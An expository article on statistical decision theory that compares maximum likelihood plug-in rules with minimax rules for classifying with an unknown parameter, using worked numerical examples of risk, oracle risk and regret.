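# Minimax and maximum likelihood strategies for decisions with an unknown parameter

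## The decision problem: an unknown parameter, data about it, and risk

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to act when the consequences depend on an unknown quantity. For example, a doctor has to interpret a test result without knowing how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. The unknown quantity is called the *parameter*, written θ (theta), and Θ is the set of its possible values. Some data about θ are usually available, but often very few. The doctor may have only a handful of earlier patients whose diagnosis later became certain.

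Two old and widely used strategies address this problem. With the *maximum likelihood strategy*, the decision-maker estimates θ by the value that makes the data most probable, then acts as if that value were true. With the *minimax strategy*, the decision-maker picks the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all values of θ. The two strategies can lead to quite different actions from the same data, and comparing them requires an exact account of what a strategy is and how its loss is measured. The mathematician Abraham Wald supplied most of that account from 1939 on. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) treated the loss as depending on the true probability distribution and the decision, and later theory has largely kept that form.

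### Two states, one signal, one label

In 1951 Herbert Robbins published a small problem that shows most of the difficulties. A statistician receives independent measurements, each normal with variance 1 and mean either +1 or −1, and has to guess every mean (Koenker and Gu, 2024, *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*). A simpler version has one object to classify and one earlier object to learn from.

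The object is in state 1 with probability θ and in state 2 with probability 1 − θ. Beforehand, the decision-maker knows only that θ lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The object produces a signal x from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 in state 1 or −1 in state 2. The decision-maker sees x and must guess the state, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The only other evidence is the *label*, or state, of one earlier object from the same source.

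In the clinic, state 1 would be "ill", x the reading on a blood test, θ the share of patients who are ill, and the label the previous patient's confirmed diagnosis. One label is weak evidence about θ. A label of 1 is nineteen times as probable when θ = 0.95 as when θ = 0.05, but it also occurs half the time when θ = 0.5.

### The general model

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, who work on pattern recognition, give a compact general version of this set-up in two papers. There is an observable signal x, a hidden state y, and for every θ in Θ a joint probability p(x, y; θ) of seeing that signal together with that state. In the example, with φ for the standard normal density, this is θ·φ(x − 1) for state 1 and (1 − θ)·φ(x + 1) for state 2. (The general theory assumes finite sets of signals, states and parameter values. For a continuous signal, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace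 sums.)

The parameter is fixed, not random. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy (2018), in *How to Formulate and Solve Statistical Recognition and Learning Problems*, explain the difference with handwriting. Suppose a machine has to recognise letters that a known team of people might have written. If someone picks the writer at random, with known probabilities, one can average over the team and treat the result as a single, abstract writer whose habits are fully known. But if one member of the team wrote every page and nobody knows which, the writer is fixed but unknown, and there are no probabilities to average with.

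What the decision-maker may have is *learning data*, written z, with a probability p(z; θ) that depends on the parameter. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy (2018), in *Minimax deviation strategies for machine learning and recognition with short learning samples*, allow almost anything to play this part: a sample of earlier signals with their states, a sample of signals alone, an expert's opinion about θ. Having no data at all is the special case in which z has only one possible value. They impose one condition. Once θ is fixed, z must be independent of the current signal and the current state, so that

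p(x, y, z; θ) = p(x, y; θ) · p(z; θ).

The learning data therefore bear on the current object only through θ. The previous patient's diagnosis is relevant to the next patient only because it is evidence of how common the disease is.

A *strategy*, or decision rule, specifies in advance what to do for each possible pair of signal x and learning data z. It may be randomized, so it is a function δ(y′ | x, z) that gives the probability of deciding on y′ after observing x and z. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1 over y′ for each pair (x, z). The rule is deterministic if they are all 0 or 1.

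*Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the game of scissors, paper and stone to show why a player might choose moves at random. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 has average winnings of zero against any opponent, whereas an opponent who knows that the player has some other habit can exploit it. Randomizing also has a technical benefit. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two strategies, their expected loss at every θ is exactly halfway between those of the two strategies. This simple behavior of mixtures makes it possible to prove general results about the whole set of strategies at once.

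The *loss* L(y, y′) measures how far the decision y′ falls short of the right one when the true state is y, whereas a utility measures how good the outcome is in absolute terms. In the MIT notes, the loss is the utility of the right decision minus the utility of the decision made. The example uses the simplest loss, 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, which Wald noted is of theoretical interest.

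The *risk* of a strategy at θ is its expected loss there:

R(δ, θ) = Σ p(z; θ) · p(x, y; θ) · δ(y′ | x, z) · L(y, y′),

where the sum runs over every combination of z, x, y and y′. The first two factors give the probability that these data, this signal and this state occur together; the third is the probability that the strategy then leads to decision y′; the last is what that decision costs. With a loss of 0 or 1 the whole sum is simply the probability of a wrong decision. It is an average over data that might turn up, so one can work it out before seeing any.

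### Risk is a curve

If θ were known, or random with known probabilities, each strategy would have a single risk, and the best would have the lowest. When θ is fixed but unknown, a strategy has a risk for each value in Θ, so one strategy can have lower risk than another at some values and higher risk at others.

This happens easily in the example. Consider rules in which the label shifts the cutoff for x by an adjustable amount c ≥ 0. After label 1, the decision-maker guesses state 1 whenever x exceeds −c. After label 2, the decision-maker guesses state 1 only when x exceeds c. When c = 0, the guess depends only on the sign of x. A larger c means more trust in the label, so after label 1, x must be more negative before the decision-maker guesses state 2.

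We first find the risk when the label is 1, writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

- If the current object is also in state 1, the guess is wrong when x falls below −c. Since x has mean +1, the probability of that is Φ(−1 − c).
- If the current object is in state 2, the guess is wrong when x exceeds −c. Now x has mean −1, and the probability is 1 − Φ(1 − c), which equals Φ(c − 1).

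Label 2 is the mirror image. The probability of error is again Φ(−1 − c) when the label matches the current state and Φ(c − 1) when it does not. So the only thing that matters about θ is how often the two objects are in the same state. Both are in state 1 with probability θ², and both are in state 2 with probability (1 − θ)². Calling the total q,

R(θ; c) = q·Φ(−1 − c) + (1 − q)·Φ(c − 1), with q = θ² + (1 − θ)².

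R(θ; c) is the risk at θ of the rule with trust c. At c = 0 the rule ignores the label, so its error probability is the same whether or not the label matches the current state, and the risk is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159 for every θ. At c = 1 the error probability is about 0.023 when the label matches and 0.5 when it does not. The risk at c = 1 therefore depends on θ. If θ = 0.95, the label matches with probability q = 0.905 and the risk is 0.068, less than half the risk of ignoring the label. If θ = 0.5, the label matches half the time and the risk rises to 0.261.

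The two curves cross near θ = 0.17 and θ = 0.83. The better choice is c = 0 when θ is between these values and c = 1 when it is outside them. Someone who knew whether θ was in that interval could choose accordingly, but θ is unknown.

The risk curves give only a partial ordering of strategies. One strategy is clearly better than another, or *dominates* it, if its risk is lower at every θ, but in most pairs, as with c = 0 and c = 1, each strategy has the lower risk at some values of θ. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy treat the choice as a problem in multi-criteria optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with options that have several scores at once. Here, each value of θ supplies one score. Choosing a best strategy requires a further rule for turning a curve into a single number, such as its highest point or a weighted average of its values, and the model so far does not determine which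 rule to use.

### Oracle risk and regret

It helps to separate the part of a strategy's risk that comes from not knowing θ from the part that would remain even if θ were known. The second part arises because the signals from the two states overlap.

An *oracle* is a decision-maker who knows θ. The *oracle risk* at θ is the smallest risk the oracle can attain, min R(δ, θ) over all strategies δ. The learning data z cannot lower this risk. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy prove this by taking any strategy that uses z and averaging its decision probabilities over z at the known θ, which gives a strategy that uses x alone and has the same risk.

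In the example, the oracle should guess whichever state is more probable given the signal. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, write the probability of state 1 given x as

θ·φ(x − 1) / [θ·φ(x − 1) + (1 − θ)·φ(x + 1)],

and the right guess is state 1 when this exceeds one half, that is, when θ·φ(x − 1) is larger than (1 − θ)·φ(x + 1). Now φ(x − 1) divided by φ(x + 1) is e²ˣ, because the squared terms in the two exponents cancel. The condition becomes e²ˣ > (1 − θ)/θ, and taking logarithms gives the rule: guess state 1 when

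x > ½·ln((1 − θ)/θ).

This is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, the density of the signal in one state divided by its density in the other. Likelihood-ratio thresholds also appear in harder problems. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) considers a classifier that may decline to decide, with limits on both kinds of error. Its "oracle rule", the best classifier available when the distributions are known, also compares the likelihood ratio with thresholds.

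At θ = 0.5 the threshold is 0 and the oracle goes by the sign of x, with a risk of 0.159. At θ = 0.95 the threshold is −1.47: state 1 is so common that only a strongly negative signal should count against it. Writing t for the threshold, the oracle errs with probability Φ(t − 1) in state 1 and Φ(−1 − t) in state 2, so the oracle risk is

θ·Φ(t − 1) + (1 − θ)·Φ(−1 − t), with t = ½·ln((1 − θ)/θ).

At θ = 0.95 the oracle risk is 0.95 × 0.0067 + 0.05 × 0.68, or about 0.040. Most of it comes from the rare objects in state 2, which the oracle misclassifies about two thirds of the time. At θ = 0.75 the oracle risk is 0.127, about 20 percent below 0.159. Koenker and Gu report about the same reduction for Robbins's problem when three quarters of the means are +1 and the batch is large.

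If the decision-maker fixes the threshold at some t and ignores the label, the last formula is a straight line in θ. Each threshold has its own line, and the oracle risk at any θ is the height of the lowest line there. The oracle curve is the lower edge of all these lines, an arch with its top at θ = 0.5. Hannan and Robbins (1955), in *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions*, accordingly called a benchmark of this kind the "envelope risk function". The line for t = 0 is horizontal and touches the arch only at its top.

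Usually no single strategy attains the oracle risk for every θ. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy call one that does an "overall optimal strategy" and describe its existence as a rare exception. The example has no such strategy, because the oracle's threshold depends on θ, which the decision-maker cannot see. Even with c chosen for θ = 0.95 (about 1.13), the rule has a risk of 0.067 at that θ, compared with the oracle's 0.040, because the label is 2 one time in twenty and the rule then shifts the threshold in the wrong direction.

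The *regret* of a strategy at θ is its risk minus the oracle risk:

regret(δ, θ) = R(δ, θ) − min R(δ′, θ), with the minimum over all strategies δ′.

Some papers, including those of Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, call it the deviation. It is never negative and is the part of the risk that knowing θ would remove. The figures for the two rules above follow, with differences taken before rounding. The figures for θ below 0.5 mirror those for θ above 0.5.

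| θ | Oracle risk | Risk, c = 0 | Regret, c = 0 | Risk, c = 1 | Regret, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| 0.75 | 0.127 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.068 | 0.028 |

The rule that ignores the label has the same risk at every θ. Its regret is zero at θ = 0.5 but large at θ = 0.95, where its risk is nearly four times an oracle's. Risk and regret can also favour different rules. Ignoring the label (c = 0) has a lower maximum risk than using it (c = 1), 0.159 against 0.261, but a higher maximum regret, 0.118 against 0.103.

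## Acting as if the most likely parameter value were true

An oracle classifies as well as anyone can because it knows θ. Someone who follows the maximum likelihood strategy first estimates θ, then classifies as an oracle would if the estimate were the true value.

1. From the learning data z, find θ̂(z), the value in Θ for which p(z; θ) is largest.
2. Given the signal x, choose the decision y′ with the smallest expected loss when θ = θ̂(z). This is the y′ that minimises Σ p(x, y; θ̂(z)) · L(y, y′), where the sum runs over the states y.

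Statisticians call p(z; θ) the *likelihood* of θ when z is fixed and θ varies. If several values tie for the largest likelihood, the decision-maker needs another rule to choose between them. With no data, every value ties, and Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy point out that estimating θ is then meaningless.

Using a different estimate in step 1 gives a different plug-in rule. Economists also call acting on an estimate as if it were true "as-if optimization", Charles Manski's term, which *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses for plug-in rules in monetary and fiscal policy. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) links the practice to a division of labour in which researchers publish estimates and planners act on them as if they were accurate. This arrangement is convenient because the researcher does not need to know what the planner stands to lose, and the planner needs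 only one number from the data.

In the running example, the likelihood of θ is θ itself after label 1 and 1 − θ after label 2. Since θ lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the estimate is 0.95 after label 1 and 0.05 after label 2. The oracle's thresholds for these two values are −1.47 and +1.47, so the maximum likelihood strategy is the rule with c = 1.47.

### Maximising over the state and the parameter together

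A different rule sometimes goes by the same name. For each possible state, the decision-maker finds the θ that maximizes the joint probability of the observations and that state, and then picks the state with the highest maximum. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy illustrate this with an image x of a letter y at an unknown position θ. The decision-maker finds the best-fitting position for each letter of the alphabet, then chooses the letter that fits best.

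This joint rule chooses the most favourable θ separately for each state, using both the learning data and the current signal. The two-step strategy estimates θ once, from the learning data alone, and uses that estimate for every state.

The difference is large in the running example. Suppose the label is 1. If the current object is also in state 1, the probability of the observations is θ²·φ(x − 1), which is largest at θ = 0.95, where θ² is 0.9025. If it is in state 2, the probability is θ(1 − θ)·φ(x + 1), which is largest at θ = 0.5, where θ(1 − θ) is 0.25. The joint rule is to guess state 1 when e²ˣ > 0.25/0.9025, or x > −0.64. So c is 0.64 instead of 1.47, and the decision-maker gives the label much less weight. From here on, "maximum likelihood strategy" means only the two-step rule.

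### A method made for estimation

The idea of choosing the parameter value that makes the data most probable is older than the name "maximum likelihood". *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) begins its history with Joseph Louis Lagrange, who showed in 1769 that a set of observations is most probable when the probabilities of the outcomes equal their observed relative frequencies. In 1778 Daniel Bernoulli multiplied the densities of several observations and looked for the value that made the product largest. According to Stigler, nobody at that time gave a reasoned defence of the method or its performance.

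Ronald Fisher named maximum likelihood and developed most of its theory. He first published the procedure in 1912, while still an undergraduate, and called it the "absolute criterion" (Hand, 2015, *From evidence to understanding*). Four years later, Karl Pearson rejected a short paper in which Fisher attacked a rival method, partly because the paper gave no convincing reason for maximising the likelihood. *R.A. Fisher and the making of maximum likelihood 1912-1922* (Aldrich, 1997) describes the justifications that Fisher tried and discarded over the decade, including "inverse probability", which treats the parameter as random.

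By 1922 Fisher had a different foundation. The object of statistical methods, wrote Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, is "the reduction of data", which means replacing a mass of observations by a few numbers that keep the relevant information. Fisher judged an estimate by three criteria:

- It is *consistent* if it equals the parameter when calculated from the whole population.
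- It is *efficient* if no other estimate has a smaller spread in large samples.
- It is *sufficient* if no other quantity calculated from the same sample adds any information about the parameter.

Fisher works through a case that applies to the labels in the running example. If x of n trials are successes, the likelihood of a success probability p is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, which is largest at p = x/n, the observed share of successes.

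The three criteria concern how close an estimate is to the parameter and how much information it keeps, and none of them involves a decision or a loss. In a decision problem, an error in the estimate may be harmless if it leaves the decision unchanged, or harmful if it reverses the decision. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy attribute the whole problem of small samples to the fact that nobody derived maximum likelihood learning from a requirement on the risk of the later decision. Efron (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood and Decision Theory*, examined how far decision theory can justify the method.

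### Why the regret vanishes with enough data

Maximum likelihood does meet one requirement on risk, which is that its regret goes to zero at every θ as the number n of learning observations grows. This holds if Θ is finite, the losses are bounded, and the observations z₁, …, zₙ are independent, each with probability p(zᵢ; θ). It also requires that no two values of θ give the observations the same distribution, since otherwise no amount of data could tell them apart.

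The first part of the proof, which follows Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, shows that the estimate is almost certain to be right when n is large. Let θ be the true value and θ′ any other. The estimate can be θ′ only if the sample is at least as probable under θ′ as under θ, which means that the average of the n terms

log [p(zᵢ; θ′) / p(zᵢ; θ)]

is zero or more. Each term has the expected value

Σ p(z; θ) · log [p(z; θ′) / p(z; θ)],

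where the sum runs over the possible observations z. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, this expected value is negative whenever the two distributions differ. By the law of large numbers, the average of the n terms settles near its negative expected value, so the probability that it is zero or more goes to zero.

For labels, with θ = 0.95 and θ′ = 0.5, the expected value is about −0.49, so each further label makes 0.5 less likely relative to 0.95 by a factor of about 1.6 on average.

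The probability of a wrong estimate when θ is true, written eₙ(θ), is at most the sum of the probabilities of picking each wrong value. There are finitely many wrong values, and each of these probabilities goes to zero, so eₙ(θ) does too.

The second part turns this into a statement about risk. Let r(t; θ) be the risk, at the true value θ, of the rule that an oracle would use if the value were t. The risk of the maximum likelihood strategy is then

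R(δ, θ) = Σ p(z; θ) · r(θ̂(z); θ),

where the sum now runs over whole samples z. If θ̂(z) = θ, the term r(θ̂(z); θ) is exactly the oracle risk. If θ̂(z) is wrong, it exceeds the oracle risk by at most B, the largest possible loss minus the smallest. Hence

regret(δ, θ) ≤ B · eₙ(θ),

and the right-hand side goes to zero. With a loss of 0 or 1, B is 1, so the regret is never more than the probability of a wrong estimate.

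The proof in Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy's paper on minimax deviation strategies contains a slip here. It uses r(θ̂(z); θ̂(z)), the oracle risk at the estimated value, instead of r(θ̂(z); θ). In the running example with θ = 0.5 and one label, the printed formula gives 0.040, but the strategy's actual risk is 0.344. The theorem still holds after the correction, because the loss from a wrong estimate is still at most B. Their companion paper uses the correct risk, although one line of its printed bound sums over all samples instead of only those with a wrong estimate.

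*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) distinguishes *pointwise* consistency, where the regret goes to zero at each θ, from *uniform* consistency, where the largest regret over Θ goes to zero. The restriction to a finite Θ matters because pointwise consistency then implies uniform consistency. For an infinite Θ it need not, because the sample size needed may grow without limit across values of θ. *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (2012) also notes that uniform convergence reduces to pointwise convergence in the discrete case it studies.

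In 1930, Harold Hotelling published a proof that maximum likelihood is consistent for a continuous variable. Stigler shows that the proof fails because it does not establish the uniformity it needs. Maximum likelihood can be inconsistent even when the parameter is discrete, and *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) includes an example. Plug-in rules can also have infinite risk if the loss is unbounded.

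### One label

The theorem gives no guarantee for the sample at hand. With one label, the maximum likelihood strategy has an error probability of about 0.007 when the label matches the current state and 0.682 when it does not. At θ = 0.5 the label matches half the time, so the risk is 0.344, more than twice the 0.159 that the decision-maker could get by ignoring the label.

At θ = 0.95 the risk is much lower, at 0.071. The label is 1 nineteen times in twenty, and the estimate is then exactly right, so the decision-maker does as well as an oracle. When the label is 2, the estimate is 0.05 and the guess is wrong about 65 percent of the time. This rare case accounts for nearly half of the total risk. A rule with c = 1, which gives the label less weight, has a slightly lower risk of 0.068 here and also does better at every other θ in the range.

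Overall, the maximum likelihood strategy beats ignoring the label only if θ is above about 0.87 or below about 0.13.

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy allow θ to take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the failure clearer. A single label gives an estimate of exactly 1 or 0. A decision-maker who acts as if that estimate were true repeats the label whatever the signal. The risk is 2θ(1 − θ), the probability that two objects are in different states. At θ = 0.5 the risk is one half, the same as for tossing a coin.

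The strategy does better with more labels. With several labels, the estimate is the share of them that are 1, raised to 0.05 or lowered to 0.95 if it falls outside the permitted range. The strategy's risk is then as follows.

| Number of labels | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.260 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.044 |
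| Oracle risk | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.040 |

The risk in each column falls towards the oracle risk, but at θ = 0.75 the strategy needs four labels to do even slightly better than ignoring them. At θ = 0.5 no number of labels can make it better than ignoring them, because an oracle would also go by the sign of x.

### Two or three noisy observations

The same thing can happen when the unknown quantity is a mean instead of a probability. In an example from Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, an object is equally likely to be in either of two states and gives off two independent normal signals, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. Their means are 2 and 0 in state 1, and 0 and θ in state 2, where θ is unknown. Ignoring x₂ and guessing state 1 whenever x₁ exceeds 1 gives an error probability of 0.159 at every θ.

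Now suppose the decision-maker also has a few observations of an object known to be in state 2, but with variance 16. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ, written θ̂, is the average of the second signals in this sample. Its standard error is 4/√n, which is 2.8 for two observations and 2.3 for three. The decision-maker then classifies the new object as if its mean in state 2 were (0, θ̂). Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy report that with samples of two or three, this strategy is worse than ignoring both the sample and x₂.

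With two observations, the maximum likelihood strategy does worse than ignoring the data only when θ is fairly close to zero. At θ = 0 the second signal, x₂, has the same mean in both states, so it is useless for telling them apart. Anyone who plugs in an estimate from two observations still relies on it, often heavily, and makes a mistake about 30 percent of the time. When θ is more than about 3 away from zero in either direction, x₂ separates the states so well that even a rough estimate helps, and the maximum likelihood strategy does better than ignoring the data.

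A small sample does not always cause trouble either. In another of Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy's experiments, the object gives off a single signal, and the learning signals come from state 2 with the same variance as the signal to be classified. They found no significant difference there between maximum likelihood and the strategy that minimises the largest regret. The trouble depends on how imprecise the estimate is and how sensitive the decision is to it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* similarly argues that, in economic policy, plugging in an estimate may be appealing only when there is little uncertainty around it. Sometimes the data do not identify a single best estimate, so the choice of which one to plug in is partly arbitrary.

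### The estimate and its uncertainty

These failures come from step 2 rather than from the likelihood. In the running example, step 1 loses no information, because the estimate from one label is sufficient in Fisher's sense. Anyone told that the estimate is 0.95 knows that the label was 1. In step 2, the decision-maker treats θ = 0.95 as a known fact, even though the likelihood of θ = 0.5 is more than half that of θ = 0.95.

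Fisher might well have objected to step 2. Uusipaikka (2008) argues in *What Did Fisher Mean by An Estimate?* that Fisher used the likelihood to find a range of plausible values, not to pick out one. In his last book, Fisher denied ever having practised estimation "without regard to its precision" and recommended graphing the likelihood as a percentage of its maximum. For a normal likelihood, values within two standard errors of the estimate have a likelihood of at least 13.5 percent of the maximum. With the same cutoff, the plausible values after label 1 run from 0.13 to 0.95, which is nearly all of Θ.

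The statistician L. J. Savage, whom Uusipaikka also quotes, read Fisher differently. He thought that Fisher normally meant by "estimation" what other people call point estimation, but he agreed that Fisher considered it ridiculous to ignore an estimate's accuracy. The defence does not depend on Fisher's intentions. Efron, in a lecture that Uusipaikka quotes, praised maximum likelihood for coming close to the best possible estimate even in small samples. Even if that is true, the plug-in rule can perform badly, because the best possible estimate may still be poor.

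Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy reach a compatible conclusion from the side of decision theory. They propose choosing the decision y′ that minimises

Σ τ(θ) · p(z; θ) · p(x, y; θ) · L(y, y′),

where the sum runs over θ and y, and the τ(θ) are weights fixed before anyone sees the data. The learning data still enter only through the likelihood p(z; θ), but now every value of θ contributes, including those with less than the maximum likelihood.

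In the running example, suppose the decision-maker uses the same label and likelihood as before but gives equal weight to all values of θ from 0.05 to 0.95. After label 1, the decision-maker compares the average of θ², which is 0.3175, with the average of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.1825. The threshold for x is ½·ln(0.1825/0.3175), or −0.28, so c falls from 1.47 to 0.28. The risk at θ = 0.5 drops from 0.344 to 0.168, close to the oracle's 0.159. The risk at θ = 0.95 rises from 0.071 to 0.114, still well below the risk of ignoring the label.

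However, the likelihood does not supply the weights. Fisher attacked equal weights as arbitrary because they depend on the scale used for the parameter. In his example, he replaced a probability p with an angle whose sine is 2p − 1. Equal weights on all angles give unequal weights on p, although both scales describe the same unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate does not have this problem, because maximizing the likelihood on either scale gives the same estimate of p.

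*Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) tries to avoid such weights by comparing actions through a qualitative form of expected utility based on the whole likelihood function. Under ordinary expected loss, the likelihood shows only how well each θ accounts for the data, so the decision-maker must choose separately how much a high risk at one θ should count against a low risk at another.

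## Guarding against the worst parameter value

With one label, the maximum likelihood strategy has an error probability of 0.344 at θ = 0.5, and a single label cannot rule that value out. A decision-maker who wants protection against such cases can judge each strategy by its largest risk anywhere in Θ. The *minimax strategy* is the one whose largest risk is smallest. In symbols, it minimises

max R(δ, θ), with the maximum over all θ in Θ,

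and the value it attains is the *minimax risk*.

In the running example, the risk of any rule with c > 0 is highest at θ = 0.5, where the label matches the current state least often. That risk is always above 0.159, the constant risk of ignoring the label, so c = 0 has the lowest worst-case risk in this family. But the definition covers every possible strategy, including randomized ones, and there are too many to check one by one. Wald avoided this problem by treating the decision as a game.

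### A game against Nature

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins the other loses. Wald began the 1949 paper with theorems about such games for two players and then applied them to statistics. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, describes the players as Nature, who chooses θ, and the statistician, who chooses δ and pays Nature the risk R(δ, θ). Nature may also pick θ at random, with weights τ(θ). The payment is then the average risk

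r(τ, δ) = Σ τ(θ) · R(δ, θ).

The payment might depend on who has to commit first.

- If the statistician commits first, Nature sees δ and picks the θ where its risk is largest. A statistician who expects this does best with the minimax strategy, and pays the minimax risk.
- If Nature commits first, the statistician sees the weights and picks the strategy with the smallest average risk under them, which is the *Bayes strategy* for τ. Nature therefore wants the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible. They are the *least favourable prior*.

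Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the statistician pays no more in the second case than in the first. John von Neumann proved that the two payments are equal if each player has finitely many basic choices and may randomize among them. Call the common value V, the minimax strategy δ* and the least favourable prior τ*. Then

R(δ*, θ) ≤ V ≤ r(τ*, δ) for every θ and every δ.

Such a pair is a *saddle point*: neither player can gain by changing their own choice while the other's stays the same.

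Nature sometimes has to randomize to reach V. Suppose that θ can only be 0.05 or 0.95 and that there is no label. If Nature openly committed to one of these values, the statistician would use the oracle's threshold for it and have an expected loss of 0.040. If Nature instead chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the two states of the object become equally likely. The statistician can then do no better than go by the sign of x, and the expected loss rises to 0.159.

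### The equal-risk test

A saddle point makes it possible to prove that a strategy is minimax without searching through the others. Suppose δ* is the Bayes strategy for some weights τ*, and τ* gives weight only to values of θ where the risk of δ* is at its maximum. Then δ* is minimax, because for any strategy δ

max R(δ, θ) ≥ r(τ*, δ) ≥ r(τ*, δ*) = max R(δ*, θ).

The first step holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term, and the second because δ* has the smallest average risk under τ*. The last holds because τ* gives weight only to values of θ where the risk of δ* is largest. In the simplest case, a Bayes strategy has the same risk at every θ, so the condition on the weights holds automatically. Wald had already connected minimax rules with constant risk in 1939, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*.

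The running example takes three steps.

1. Look for a rule with constant risk. Of the fixed thresholds that ignore the label, only 0 has this property.
2. Look for weights that make this rule a Bayes strategy. An oracle who knows that θ = 0.5 uses the threshold 0 whatever the label, so putting all the weight on θ = 0.5 works.
3. Check that the rule does as badly at θ = 0.5 as anywhere. It does, since its risk is constant.

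Going by the sign of x, or c = 0, is therefore minimax among all strategies that use the signal and the label.

Without the label, any prior on θ with an average of 0.5 is least favourable. Once the statistician has the label, only the prior with all its weight on 0.5 remains least favourable, because under any other prior with that average the label gives information about θ that can be used to reduce the average risk. Under equal weights on all values from 0.05 to 0.95, the statistician can bring the average risk down to 0.150. With half the weight on 0.05 and half on 0.95, it falls to 0.067.

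Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, shows that if a least favourable prior gives any weight to a value of θ, every minimax strategy has risk exactly V at that value. In harder problems, one can therefore guess which values have weight under the prior, look for a strategy with equal risks at those values, and then apply the test.

Symmetry often suggests the guess, as in this simplified version of a puzzle by Savage. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. Someone has to guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin first costs 1. There are six possibilities, since any of the three coins may be the odd one, and it may be a penny or a dime. With equal weights on all six, the average costs are as follows.

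| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Guess without looking | 4 |
| Look at a coin, then guess regardless | 5 |
| Look at a coin and guess the same kind | 6⅓ |
| Look at a coin and guess the other kind | 3⅔ |

The last plan is best on average, but always looking at coin 1 costs 9 whenever coin 1 is the odd one. Choosing the coin at random makes the expected cost 3⅔ in all six cases. That strategy passes the test, so it is minimax.

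### Data that cannot lower the worst-case risk

In the coin puzzle, the minimax strategy makes use of an observation. In the running example it ignores the label, and more labels would not change this. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy prove a general theorem to this effect. Suppose the problem without learning data already has a saddle point at a single parameter value. That is, there are a value θ* and a strategy δ*, based on x alone, such that

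- δ* has the smallest possible risk at θ*, and
- the risk of δ* is largest at θ*.

Then no learning data z, of any kind or amount, can lower the worst-case risk. For any strategy δ that uses z,

max R(δ, θ) ≥ R(δ, θ*) ≥ R(δ*, θ*) = max R(δ*, θ).

The middle step holds because δ* already attains the oracle risk at θ*, which learning data cannot lower.

In the running example, θ* is 0.5 and δ* decides by the sign of x. With ten labels, the maximum likelihood strategy has less than a third of the risk of δ* at θ = 0.95. A minimax decision-maker still prefers δ*, because its risk at θ = 0.5 is lower by 0.014. The example with two or three noisy observations works the same way, except that θ* is 0, the value at which the second signal is useless.

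Robbins noticed a special case in the problem of many objects, and Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy suspect that others have discovered the general fact many times. They also show that its condition is common. It holds whenever Θ is closed under mixing, meaning that for any weights on Θ, some single θ gives the same joint distribution of signal and state as the weighted mixture. Nature then never needs to randomize. In the running example, a mixture of several values of θ gives the same distribution as their average, which also lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

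The theorem can hold without this property. In another example, the two states are equally likely and the signal x is a point in the plane. Its coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, and its mean is m₁ in state 1 and m₂ in state 2. The decision-maker knows only that m₁ lies in M₁ and m₂ in M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are closed convex sets with no point in common. (A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.) Θ is not closed under mixing, because a mixture of different normal distributions is not normal, but there is still a saddle point.

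1. Take the point m₁* in M₁ and the point m₂* in M₂ that are closest together, and let d be the distance between them.
2. If these are the true means, the best rule is to guess the state whose mean is nearer to x. The boundary between the two guesses cuts the segment from m₁* to m₂* in half at a right angle, and the error probability is Φ(−d/2).
3. Now keep this boundary and let m₁ be any other point of M₁. The error probability in state 1 depends only on how far m₁ is from the boundary on its own side, and no point of M₁ is nearer than m₁*. If one were, convexity would put the segment from m₁* to that point inside M₁, and a short step along it would lead closer to m₂*. But m₁* and m₂* are already as close as possible. The same reasoning applies to m₂, so the closest pair is the worst case for this rule.

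For instance, let M₁ be the vertical segment from (−1, −3) to (−1, 3) and M₂ the one from (1, −3) to (1, 3). The minimax rule classifies by the sign of the first coordinate and has an error probability of 0.159 for every pair of means. If the true means are (−1, 3) and (1, −3), an oracle would be wrong less than once in a thousand. A moderate sample of labelled objects would show roughly where the means are. But it could not lower the worst-case risk, because the two means might be at the same height, and then only the first coordinate helps to distinguish the classes.

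### When minimax does use the data

A strategy's risk at each θ is at least the oracle risk, so its largest risk is at least the maximum of the oracle curve. Where the theorem applies, a strategy that uses no data already achieves this lower bound. Data can reduce the largest risk only when every strategy without data has a largest risk above the bound.

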